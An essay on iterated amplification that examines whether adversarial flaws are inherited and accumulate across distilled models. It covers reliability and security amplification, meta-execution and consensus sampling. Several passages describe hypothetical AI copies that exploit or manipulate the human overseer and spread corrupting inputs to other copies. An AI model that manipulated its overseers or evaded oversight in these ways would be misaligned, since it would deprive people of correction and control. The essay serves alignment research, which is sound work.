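# Whether adversarial vulnerabilities pass from one distilled model to the next in iterated amplification

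## Iterated amplification and the question of inherited flaws

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training AI systems on tasks that a person cannot easily perform or judge alone. It produces a series of models, each more capable than the last if all goes well. A person works with many copies of the current model, and the next model learns from what this slow, composite system does. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the method in the mid-2010s. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described it formally and reported experiments on toy problems.

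Since each model learns from a system built out of its predecessor, a weakness in one model could pass to the next. The weaknesses at issue are inputs on which an otherwise competent model goes badly wrong, and an attacker can often find them by searching. If they survive each round of training and each round adds more, the last model in the series may have far more of them than the first. But the last model may be the safest of all if the process removes them faster than it adds them. Researchers have argued for both outcomes.

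### The loop, step by step

Iterated amplification starts with a human, H, and an initial model, A0. H breaks a question into subquestions, sends each one to a separate copy of A0, and combines the replies into a final answer. This step is called amplification, and the system made up of H and the copies, written Amplify(H, A0), is called the amplified overseer. It should answer better than A0 alone, but each answer takes many calls to the model and some of H's time.

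Distillation makes the system fast again. Developers train a single new model, A1, to reproduce the overseer's answers or to earn its approval. H then works with copies of A1, the system Amplify(H, A1) supplies the training signal for A2, and so on. The forum post *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* condenses the procedure into one recursive definition:

A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n)))

H stays in the formula at every round; only the assistants change.

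Suppose the question is whether to rent a particular flat. H asks one copy of A0 to read the thirty-page lease and list any unusual clauses, another to compare the rent with similar flats nearby, and a third to estimate the commute. H reads the three short answers and decides. A1 learns from many such decisions to judge a flat, including its lease, in one pass. In the next round, H can ask copies of A1 to judge individual flats and use their answers to decide a bigger question, such as which of forty flats suits a family that may have to move again in two years.

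In the 2018 experiments, the model began by answering at random, so H had to do all the work at first. The model learned to copy the simplest answers, H used those to answer slightly harder questions, and the model's training targets kept changing as the cycle repeated. The tasks were artificial (one was to find the distance between two points in a 64-point network), and a hand-written program stood in for the human. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned at worst modestly more slowly than one trained on the correct answers. This is evidence that the loop can run stably, but the comparison covered only accuracy and speed of learning, so it doesn't show how well the resulting models would resist an attacker.

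To save H's time, the experimenters in that set-up trained a second model to imitate H's part (choosing subquestions and combining answers) and used it in H's place to generate the training data. The overseer therefore contained two learned models, and either could have had weaknesses for the final model to inherit. The final model also does not keep the breakdown into subquestions. It learns to go from question to answer, and may do so by shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. So if the overseer is hard to attack because each copy handles only a small piece, the final model may not be as hard to attack.

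### Imitation and reward

Distillation comes in two main forms. In imitation, the new model learns to predict what the overseer would answer. In reinforcement learning, the new model produces an answer, the overseer scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The 2018 experiments used imitation, though Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use reinforcement learning.

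According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, distillation in his plan combines imitation, reinforcement learning and techniques for robustness, such as teams that invent situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The FAQ addresses the concern that small losses in imitation might be tolerable once but not after 100 rounds. It answers that imitation mostly serves to get the new model started. The overseer's scoring, which includes questioning the model about its reasons, is supposed to ensure good behaviour. The FAQ describes each round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation, so that the overseer stays stronger than the model it trains.

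A model trained by imitation isn't rewarded for finding questions that confuse the overseer, because it is trained only to match the overseer's answers. With reinforcement learning, if some odd kind of answer gets an undeserved high score, training pushes the model towards that kind of answer. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI used its own subjective judgement to rate the risk, under several training schemes, that the main system exploits its helper. It rated the risk "high" for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and "medium" for iterated amplification by imitation. In the medium case, the system has little incentive to exploit its helper but a high ability to do so, since a model that consults copies of itself may have a good deal of information about its own weak spots.

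### Adversarial inputs and average performance

An adversarial input is one that someone has constructed or selected to make a model fail, and the best-known examples are images. Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change in each of its internal parameters would affect its error, then adjusting the parameters to reduce that error. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains how an attacker can apply the same calculation to an image's pixels, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the pixels to increase the error. The altered image looks unchanged to a person, but the network may give it a wrong label with great confidence. With a language model, the attacker searches over wordings instead of pixels.

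High accuracy on ordinary inputs gives little protection against adversarial ones. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random ones, so its error rate was very probably below about 3 in 10 million. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes ended inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, which put some points on the spheres on the wrong side of the boundary. Random testing had almost no chance of finding these points, but an attacker can search for them deliberately.

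Whether this matters depends on the use. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) considered settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. They built a filter to block any continuation from a text generator in which somebody comes to harm. They then used adversarial training, the standard remedy, by having people search for failures with a software tool and training the filter on them. FAR.AI cites the study as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after substantial adversarial training.

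### Random and consistent failure

Two models that both fail 1% of the time on average can fail in different ways. One might have a 1% chance of failing on any input, while the other always fails on one input in 100 and answers the rest perfectly.

Repetition helps the first model a great deal. If three copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies fail, so the error rate drops from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. Christiano calls this way of combining copies reliability amplification. The loop needs something like it because splitting questions makes random failures more frequent. If an answer depends on ten subanswers and each fails 1% of the time, the whole answer fails nearly 10% of the time. Voting doesn't help the second model, because all three copies fail together on the bad input. Voting can even do harm in intermediate cases. If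 each copy fails 60% of the time on some input, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a consistent failure on inputs that someone can search for. An attack is an input or series of inputs that triggers the failure, and a model's security is how hard it is to find an attack. Christiano proposed a separate remedy, security amplification, which combines copies of a model so that attacks on the combined system are harder to find than attacks on one copy.

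### Two links and a third source

A flaw in A0 must pass through two steps to reach A1. In the flat example, a certain sentence placed anywhere in a lease might make A0 report that the lease contains nothing unusual.

The first link runs from the model to the overseer. H sends the lease to a copy of A0, the copy reports no unusual clauses, and H, who has not read the lease, has no obvious reason to doubt it. In that case the overseer has the flaw too. FAR.AI warns that a bad response at one point in the tree of subquestions could "infect" the rest. But the flaw might not reach the overseer. H might send each clause to a different copy, so that the sentence affects only one report, or might notice that the rent is suspiciously low and ask again. FAR.AI also points out that a model choosing its own subquestions has reason to avoid the ones it is likely to get wrong.

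The second link runs from the overseer to the next model. If leases with the adversarial sentence appear in the training questions, A1 learns the wrong answer directly. But most attacks are rare or bizarre inputs that would hardly ever appear by chance. When the training data contain no example of the failure, A1 acquires it only if it learns the general habit behind it. A flaw could also persist because the network is reused. Christiano and colleagues kept training the same network instead of building a new one for each generation, and in a set-up like theirs an old flaw might remain because no training example disturbed it.

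Training also creates flaws that no earlier model had. In the spheres experiment, the network learned a faulty boundary even though the labels were perfect, so an overseer with no flaws could still produce a model with some. Researchers have long disagreed about how many. In a 2018 exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of Christiano's approach, predicted that gradient-based training would keep producing "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano thought it more likely that getting every slightly altered image right takes a larger model and more data than getting most of them right, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

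The essay tentatively favours Christiano's view because of a later experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They trained image classifiers to resist small alterations and then attacked them with larger ones, up to a distance of 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs differ by about 130. The altered images also changed human viewers' judgements, while random alterations of the same size did not. The classifiers' remaining errors had come to resemble human ones, which is encouraging about training. But H evidently has exploitable inputs too, which is a concern because H takes part in every round.

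Flaws that arise independently can also be hard to distinguish from inherited ones. An adversarial image made for one network often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. One explanation, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* credits to Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, is that the networks rely on the same patterns in the data, which predict the right label but which people don't notice. Two models could then share a flaw even if neither learned from the other. Finding the same weakness in A1 and A2 therefore does not establish that A2 inherited it. Establishing that requires a comparison model that learned the same task from a different teacher.

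### A bookkeeping model

Some simple arithmetic, made up for illustration and not drawn from the literature, shows how the two links and the new flaws combine. Let F(n) be the number of flaws in the nth model, s the share of them that pass both links, and b the number of new flaws that each round of training adds. Then

F(n+1) = s·F(n) + b

If 90% of flaws show up in the overseer and training copies 90% of those, s is 0.81. As long as s is below 1, the number of flaws approaches b/(1 − s), regardless of the starting number. If b = 10 and the first model has no flaws, the number changes as follows.

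| Share passed on (s) | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 | settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 100 | settles at 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | grows without limit |

The number of flaws grows without limit only if both links pass on every flaw. If each round removes even a tenth of the flaws, the number levels off, though at five times the level it would reach if each round removed half. Short experiments would have trouble distinguishing a high ceiling from unlimited growth. If each round adds 10 flaws, a process with a ceiling of 100 has 27 after three rounds, and one with no ceiling has 30.

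The model treats all flaws as equally likely to survive, which is probably its worst simplification. Suppose that of every ten new flaws, nine vanish in the next round and one always passes. An experimenter who measured the first transfer would put s at 0.1 and expect a ceiling of about 11, but the durable flaws would accumulate indefinitely at one per round. The model also doesn't allow for a flaw that grows stronger as it is passed on. The forum post *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* describes a test of a related possibility, in which experimenters gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs.

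The number of flaws is also a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only one. A model with a hundred flaws that each take a year to find is more secure than one with a single flaw that takes an afternoon. The total could fall in every round while the easiest attack stayed as easy as it was in A0.

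## The argument that flaws are inherited and accumulate

The pessimistic view of iterated amplification is that nearly every flaw passes from one model to the next, and each round of training adds more. (In the bookkeeping model, s is close to 1 and b is well above zero.) Much of the case comes from Christiano himself, who described the difficulties in 2016 while proposing remedies. Yudkowsky and other critics largely accept his account but doubt the remedies.

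### Flaws that begin with the human

Human judgement fails badly on some inputs. Christiano mentions trickery, threats and bugs in the interface a person uses to give judgements, and he expects others because complicated systems in computer security usually turn out to have many vulnerabilities. A model that imitates people well will imitate their failures on these inputs too. He writes that the flaw "seems to be inherited by any agent trained to imitate human behavior", and he thinks the same of a model that learns to win human approval.

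Suppose H, the person judging leases, stops reading critically whenever a clause cites a court ruling. A1 learns from H's decisions and picks up the same habit, so a landlord who invents a ruling can fool both. The premise assumes that the imitator is competent. If no lease in the training data cited a ruling, A1 could acquire the weakness only by learning H's general deference to legal authority from other documents. A better imitator would probably learn more of these general habits, so inheritance may become more complete as models improve. H also takes part in every round, so each new model has another chance to learn habits the last one missed.

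Copying is never exact, and its errors also matter. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, argued that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he thought the trustworthiness of an inexact one depends on how it differs from the original. He would more or less trust a copy of Christiano that was identical except for being slightly less intelligent. A copy that merely passes for human in conversation could have any defect that people can't detect. Christiano replied that he didn't consider perfect imitation plausible and wasn't relying on it. Both therefore expect A1 to have roughly H's weaknesses plus whatever the copying adds.

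### Why more copies do not help by themselves

Splitting a question into ten parts raises a 1% failure rate to about 9.6%. If distillation reproduces this rate in the next model, splitting that model's questions into ten parts raises it to 63%.

Voting can reverse this trend when failures are independent. If each copy fails with probability ε, the majority of three copies fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. The table below extends the arithmetic over three rounds, assuming that every question splits into ten parts, that one bad part spoils the whole answer, and that distillation copies the failure rate exactly.

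| Method | Failure rate at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Three copies vote on each part | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| Three copies vote on each part | 5% | 7% | 13% | 39% |
| Three copies vote, on an input that defeats every copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With these numbers the threshold is about 3.5%. Above it, splitting adds failures faster than voting removes them, so voting keeps failures from accumulating only in a system that is already fairly reliable. Voting does nothing in the last row, where an attacker has found an input on which all the copies fail together.

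Language models sometimes agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined how language models reach a consensus on medical questions over several rounds. When shown counter-evidence, the models abandoned a wrong consensus in 14.0–26.5% of cases and a correct one in only 3.3–5.5%. An overseer could use this difference as a warning sign, since a consensus that the models abandon is more likely to be wrong. But at least 73% of the wrong consensuses held, and the study used medical questions, not inputs that an attacker had optimised to fool the models.

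H is supposed to be a further check, but H sees mostly what the copies report. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out that the copies summarise the information and predict the consequences of each option, so they can push H towards almost any decision. If all the copies have the same bias and can sway H, the effect is much the same as if they had agreed on a plan.

### Reliability amplification

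Christiano's remedy for random failures is more elaborate than a majority vote because many tasks have no single right answer for the good copies to agree on. He treats each copy as a random draw that produces an aligned agent, one trying to do what its operator wants, with probability 1 − ε, and an adversary with probability ε. Three copies discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

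If all three copies are aligned, the result should be fine. If two or more are adversaries, the procedure fails, but the probability of that is only O(ε²), meaning at most a fixed multiple of ε². A single adversary among the three is more likely, with probability about 3ε. If the group then chose at random, the adversary's proposal would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be about ε again. So any gain depends on the aligned copies recognising good proposals more often than chance. If they always succeed, the failure rate drops from ε to O(ε²). Christiano calls this the best case and thinks a reduction by some constant factor is more likely.

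The procedure works only if the aligned copies can reach a consensus. Suppose 99 of 100 flats would suit a family and each copy picks one at random. If the copies with good picks can't agree among themselves, nothing distinguishes the bad flat from the rest, and voting can't bring the error rate below 1%. Tasks with many steps are harder still, because three copies may propose first moves from three different plans. Once the group adopts one of these moves, it depends on the copy that proposed it, and if that copy fails later, the other two can't take over. Christiano answers that the copies have to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

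The copies must also be of roughly equal ability. If the adversary is much cleverer than the others, it can bias the choice between the two aligned proposals towards the one more likely to go wrong, for reasons too subtle for the aligned copies to foresee. The discussion takes time each copy would otherwise spend on the problem, so it improves reliability but reduces capability somewhat.

Christiano expressed this trade-off as an inequality. Say that splitting questions gains an amount g of capability and makes failures f times as frequent, while voting loses an amount c of capability and makes failures r times rarer. The loop can improve both capability and reliability if

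g / log f > c / log r

For example, if splitting makes failures 10 times as frequent and voting makes them 100 times rarer, one step of voting offsets the failures added by two steps of splitting. The loop then makes progress as long as the two splitting steps add more capability than the voting step removes. Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He also warned that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, "cascading failures could well be a fatal problem" for attempts to build a strong aligned agent out of weak ones.

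None of this deals with shared flaws. In Christiano's model, each copy is good or bad from the moment the system draws it, regardless of the input. He treated inputs that make almost every copy fail as a separate problem, which security amplification is meant to solve. So the critics are right that voting can't remove an inherited flaw, but Christiano never claimed that it could.

### How a bad answer spreads

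A wrong subanswer may travel up the tree of questions to H unless a cross-check stops it. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, described a more serious failure, in which an input turns a copy against the system. The input might be a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail or the human equivalent of an adversarial image. The copy could come across it by chance, or an attacker could put it into the original question. The corrupted copy can then include the same attack in its messages to other copies, and the attack will probably work on them too because they are the same model.

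Whether corruption spreads matters a great deal in a large overseer. Suppose each call to a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting it, and the overseer makes a million calls to answer one question. The chance of at least one corruption is then about 63%. If the corruption stays where it started, perhaps one subanswer in a million is bad, and the rest of the system may well compensate for it. If the corruption spreads, the overseer fails on most questions. Voting then doesn't help much, because the voters may be corrupt as well.

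Saunders thought this was why Christiano wanted to restrict what each copy may see. On Saunders's reading, Christiano believed an overseer without such restrictions would probably become misaligned after some number of rounds. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also says that infection of the question tree could make training unstable.

### New errors in every round

The pessimistic case relies on both inherited flaws and the "squiggles" that Yudkowsky predicted in his 2018 exchange with Christiano. He argued that a powerful AI system is likely to run into squiggles even without an attacker, because searching for good plans constantly produces unusual inputs, some of which will fall on a squiggle.

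Yudkowsky further objected that a model with squiggles may not be neutral when it supplies the training signal for the next model in a chain. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure of small corrective adjustments, has no aims of its own. He also doubted that such a scheme would work without a long struggle. Generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks that train against each other, took far longer than six months to become stable. He thought that if elaborate recursive training worked at the first attempt, those networks would have too.

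Attempts to build robust models mostly support his narrower point that training leaves exploitable errors. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system on a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, although researchers had worked on defences for image classifiers for nearly a decade. One of the best defences, DiffPure, correctly classified 74% of ordinary photographs in a standard collection but only 43% after small adversarial changes. FAR.AI's subjective estimate was a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve the problem.

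Christiano replied that a training loop learns from whatever strange inputs the system is currently producing. When the system starts to produce new ones, it makes mistakes on them, training corrects the mistakes, and their total over a long run stays bounded. He also thought Yudkowsky had the target wrong. In his view, the model only has to avoid catastrophic failures, meaning ones that nobody could recover from even if they happened in the laboratory, rather than match human judgement in every detail. It can do this by staying well away from anything that might be irreversible. He said this depends on two hopes: that leaving such a wide margin isn't much harder than doing the task, and that training can distinguish models that always leave it from models that sometimes don't.

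Another participant in the exchange objected that an ambitious project consists of many small decisions. A few random mistakes do little harm, but many decisions that are each slightly wrong in the same way could cause a catastrophe, though none would look catastrophic on its own.

Christiano's reply seems strong for mistakes that the system runs into by itself, but much weaker for attacks, because the bound covers only inputs that occurred in training and an attacker will choose one that didn't. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that a model could train well and still "perform arbitrarily poorly after deployment" until someone corrected it, and that finding every possible mistake beforehand would take perfect adversarial training. He had also written that security amplification removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human and leaves those that the learning process introduces.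 So both sides expect each round to add some flaws, but they disagree about whether adversarial training can reduce them to a tolerable number.

The amplification step can add flaws even when every copy is aligned. Suppose someone wants to raise a video site's revenue. One group of copies decides to increase the number of views, and another group, which isn't told about revenue, increases the number by counting each view three times. Yudkowsky illustrated the general point with people who each carry out one step of a computer program that none of them understands, so their good character has no influence on what the program does. Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, and that the task is to combine the copies without creating them. He said he hoped to settle the disagreement by experiment.

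### Induction over many rounds

People usually argue by induction that the last model in the series is trustworthy, because H is trustworthy and each round preserves whatever makes the system trustworthy. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that an AI system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. For example, a spam filter serves its users well as long as it can't influence which messages people send.

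A check might establish that A(n+1) is safe when it attempts the same tasks as A(n) with the same range of actions. But developers want A(n+1) because it can do more than A(n), so they will give it new tasks and a wider range of actions, which the check doesn't cover. A flaw can therefore become dangerous without changing. For example, an early model that is fooled by invented court rulings might put one family in a bad flat, but the same weakness could affect a whole country if a later model drafts housing law.

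Christiano later told the post's author that he meant something stronger by alignment. By his definition, an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and also judges more capable successors in a way that preserves alignment, including this ability to judge. That property passes from round to round more or less by definition, but H and A0 must have it at the start, and it is much harder to verify than good behaviour. One commenter imagined an AI whose successors each use ten times as much energy as the model before. If the original uses one watt, the tenth successor uses 10 gigawatts. The early models could pass every sensible check, because nobody would object to an AI that uses 10 watts instead of one.

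The post also describes the series of models as a random walk, in which each step satisfies some imperfect local test but nothing determines where the series ends up. How worrying this is depends on whether the steps tend in the same direction. A walker who takes 100 equal steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, compared with 100 if every step goes the same way. The post suggests that a consistent direction could arise if H asks several copies for a plan and stops at the first one that appeals. Distillation would then favour models that win H's acceptance quickly, and a few rounds could produce skilled manipulators.

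Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo has an outside measure of success, because the rules of Go determine who wins, so errors of judgement eventually lead to lost games. A system that amplifies its own judgement can use only that judgement to check whether it is improving. Christiano answered that people who could think for long enough would converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

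Christiano also expects small deviations from safe behaviour to shrink from one round to the next, because an agent that wants to keep its operator in control will want to hear about its own mistakes. If he is right, gradual drift does not accumulate like a random walk. This is less reassuring about attacks, because a model that fails only on one peculiar input shows no gradual drift to correct. Christiano recognised that such failures are discrete events and that preventing them takes other techniques.

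### What needs one round and what needs many

Much of this argument would hold even if training stopped after A1, because A1 has H's weaknesses, every copy of A1 shares them, and a corrupting message can spread among the copies while they work on a single question. Christiano accepts nearly all of this part. It is enough to show that, unless something removes flaws, the final model will be at least roughly as exploitable as the person it learned from.

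The claim that the last model has far more flaws than the first requires old flaws to survive round after round while new ones appear. Yudkowsky's argument gives reason to think that every model in the series has squiggles, but not that the hundredth has more than the first. If A2's squiggles fall in different places from A1's and replace them, the total stays about the same.

Accumulation is most plausible for errors that the copies can't recognise. A mistake that an aligned copy can spot will probably lose the vote, but one that looks right to every copy wins and goes into the training data. It then appears in thousands of copies in the next round, where it may affect the answers to many other questions. How common such errors are and how faithfully distillation copies them are empirical questions.

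The objection about growing power also depends on many rounds, but not on the number of flaws growing. It is hard to avoid by taking smaller steps, because they make each new model easier for its predecessor to check but also require more rounds. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving the property that matters, the property has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

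### Models that do not share flaws

Voting among copies of one model fails against an attack because the copies have the same flaws, which separately trained models might not share. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a way to combine several models that limits the harm a bad one can do, even if nobody knows which one is bad.

The procedure takes k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe. It picks one of them at random and draws an answer from it. It then calculates the probability that each of the k models would have given this answer, and accepts the answer with probability

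(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, up to R times in all, and after that it declines to answer.

Suppose an attack makes one of three models give a harmful answer half the time, while the other two, which are safe, would each give it once in a billion. The average of the two lowest probabilities is one in a billion, and the average of all three is about one in six. The procedure divides the first average by the second to get the probability of acceptance, so it accepts the harmful answer about six times in a billion when the attacked model proposes it. It always accepts an ordinary answer to which all three models give the same probability. But if the attack works on two of the three models, the two lowest probabilities are one in a billion and one half, and the procedure accepts the harmful answer 75% of the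 time when either attacked model proposes it.

Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds however "unsafe" is defined and however the other models behave. A larger R weakens the guarantee but makes a refusal to answer less likely. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2 (where 1 means they give every answer the same probability), the chance of a refusal is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and 4% for R = 30.

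The reliance on overlap is a serious practical limitation, because two safe language models can phrase the same advice in many different ways. Their overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, in which case the procedure nearly always refuses. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time. If the safe models have a risk of one in a billion and R is 30, the bound is 3 in 100 million for a single call, but it adds up to 3% for an overseer that makes a million calls.

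Iterated amplification as Christiano described it would gain nothing from consensus sampling, because the copies in the overseer are identical. They all give an answer the same probability, so the ratio is always 1 and the procedure accepts whatever the first copy proposes. To benefit from it, developers would have to train several series of models separately and have them answer together. Even then, if every series learned from the same H, they could all have H's weaknesses. Even networks with no common teacher are often fooled by the same adversarial images.

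Kalai and colleagues expected consensus sampling to do more against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models regardless of who trained them. By the same reasoning, consensus sampling would probably do more against new errors from a single training run than against flaws that every series inherits from H.

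## The argument that splitting inputs into small pieces removes flaws

Identical copies of a model fail on the same inputs, so having them vote doesn't protect against an attack. In 2016 Christiano proposed giving each copy a different small piece of the input, so that no copy receives the whole attack. If this works, the overseer made up of these copies answers correctly even on inputs that would make any single copy fail. The next model then learns from correct answers and doesn't inherit the flaw.

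### Multiplying the difficulty of an attack

In Christiano's illustration of security amplification, an agent A answers in a second, and A⁺, a more secure system built from copies of A, takes a day. He wants each round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack, because adding to it would take too many rounds. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find a bad input for A. After 20 rounds, the attacker would need three weeks if each round added a day, but about 2,900 years if each round doubled the time.

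However, how hard an input is to find depends on the search method. An input that is hard to find by guessing may be easy to find for an attacker who has a copy of the model and can calculate which changes increase its error. Christiano asks only that some notion of difficulty rise substantially in each round. That makes the goal easier to reach but less valuable, since an attacker will use whichever method is still easy.

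If each system makes 1,000 calls to the system below it, three levels take a billion calls. Distillation avoids this by training a fast model to reproduce A⁺ before the next level is built. The models don't have to become more capable from one level to the next, since the aim is only to remove weaknesses that came from H.

Christiano states two limits to this argument. The first agent must already be fairly secure, because if random inputs often defeat it, random small pieces will too. He thinks a person is secure enough, because people are relatively hard for other people to exploit. The second limit is that the process removes only the human's flaws, and it can't help if the network can't represent secure behavior. In the bookkeeping model, splitting reduces s but not b, so even if s fell to zero, the last model would still have the b flaws from its own training.

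### How meta-execution works

Christiano splits the input with a procedure he calls meta-execution. Its basic unit is a message, which consists of a short text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the agent. A copy can pass on a pointer to a message, or ask another copy about the message's contents, without reading that message itself.

A thirty-page lease becomes a tree in which the lease points to its clauses, each clause to its sentences and each sentence to its words. The copy at the top sees only a question such as "What should the tenant know about X?", where X is a pointer to the lease. It can open a pointer, start a new copy, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by replying. Nothing in the tree changes, so a copy that has answered a question counts as a new copy with a memory of the exchange, and the original remains available without that memory.

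The system starts with a budget of, for example, a billion operations, and each copy divides its share among the copies it consults. A copy that runs out must reply immediately. The system can turn the final message into an action by using yes-or-no questions and repeating any question that gets a different answer.

Some copies read small pieces of the original input. The rest read only messages written by other copies, which are intended to be safe for them to process. An attacker who controls the input therefore has to find something that still does harm after the copies have processed it, and Christiano hopes this is much harder.

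### A magic phrase

Christiano's simplest example is an agent that fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", though nobody in the system knows this. A sufficiently clever overseer might discover the flaw and avoid it, but Christiano doesn't count that as a solution. He wants the method to protect weak agents, even against attackers cleverer than they are, so it has to fix flaws that nobody has identified.

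In meta-execution, three separate copies read the words "not", "playing" and "solitaire". Another copy receives a sentence made of three pointers and asks what role each word plays. It builds a representation of the meaning, roughly that someone lacks a certain property, with a pointer to the property of currently playing a certain game. The system can then reason about the sentence even though no copy has read the whole phrase.

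One of the copies could still produce the phrase while writing to another. Christiano also considers a harder case, in which the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase, perhaps while guessing how "not playing so" will end. He answers that if the copies distrust the input and randomly vary what they write, an attacker can't easily force them to produce one particular unusual phrase. This wouldn't help an agent that fails on a common phrase such as "one more", but Christiano would say that such an agent wasn't secure enough to start with.

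The phrase may also turn up by chance in a long computation. So the argument depends on splitting to turn a failure that happens every time into an occasional one, which reliability amplification can then make rarer.

Reading a thousand-word message one word at a time would take a lot of computation, but the work can be spread over several rounds. In the first round, copies that each see a single word work together to interpret sentences, and A1 learns from their answers to handle whole sentences. In the next round, copies of A1 read the message one sentence at a time. A1 sees sentences that contain the magic phrase, but it learned from an overseer that understood them. Whether the flaw is gone depends on how well A1 generalises from those answers, and on whether its network already had the flaw before this round of training.

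### Compelling arguments and broken intuitions

Splitting text into words can't protect an agent from a bad argument, because the agent eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano imagines an agent that judges human arguments well but now has to judge arguments from something more intelligent, some of which might persuade it of almost anything.

Here the copies would have to judge the argument without any one of them reading all of it. One copy might receive the question "Does conclusion X follow from premises Y and Z?", with pointers in place of X, Y and Z, and ask other copies about each. Another copy could then decide whether the listed steps justify the conclusion.

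If the system still reaches the wrong verdict, a single step may have been unreasonably persuasive, and splitting that step further might help. Or the list of steps may mislead the copy that reviews it. An attacker could look for an argument that is convincing and stays convincing when someone describes it as a list of steps, then describes the review of those steps, and so on without end. Christiano calls such an argument a fixed point. If one exists, further rounds stop helping, because finding an attack never gets harder than finding the fixed point.

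Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example. He also wasn't sure that an argument which survived every level of review would count as a flaw, since the agent would be convinced for reasons it endorses. This seems too generous, because a mistaken principle that H sincerely holds could pass every review. Suppose H accepts any clause that cites a court ruling. If H reviews a record of a copy accepting a clause for that reason, H will probably approve of the reasoning too. A copy could ask whether the ruling exists, but only if H is in the habit of checking such things.

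The third example is a judgement that H can't break down. A person may be able to answer some questions by intuition in twenty seconds without being able to explain where the answer came from. Most of these answers may be right, but a few could be badly wrong. Christiano's example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make an important decision depend on that question.

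The system can check the intuition by varying the details at random, looking at answers to similar questions, and searching for reasons why the intuition might be unreliable. It can also treat the intuition as one piece of evidence, so that a single alarming thought experiment doesn't settle the matter. These checks should work against flaws that depend on a particular wording, but they would be less effective against a bias that affects every version of the question.

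All three examples are thought experiments. Christiano suggested testing the argument with people by choosing a simple idea and seeing whether a group could make decisions through meta-execution without any member encountering that idea, even when an adversary supplied the input. He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic, but he reported no measurements of how hard the resulting system was to attack.

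### The complexity argument

Christiano later tried to make the reasoning more precise. Suppose every question has a numerical complexity, and the simplest attack on a single copy has complexity kA. If the overseer splits questions of complexity kA or slightly more into pieces that are all below kA, those pieces are too simple to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

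The argument needs five things:

1. a procedure for splitting questions;
2. a suitable definition of complexity;
3. a proof that every question above some basic level, k0, splits into strictly simpler ones;
4. evidence that all questions below k0 are safe;
5. a reason to think that the group behaves well if all its members do.

Meta-execution is the proposed procedure. For complexity, Christiano imagined picking a question at random using a mixture of every strategy he might think of that wasn't actively malicious. One strategy matters most. Half the time, he picks a random question, imagines answering it, and then picks at random one of the subquestions that arise. If µ(Q) is the probability that the whole process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

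k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

The unit of complexity is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. A question with a complexity of 40 bits comes up about once in a trillion draws, and each additional bit halves the probability.

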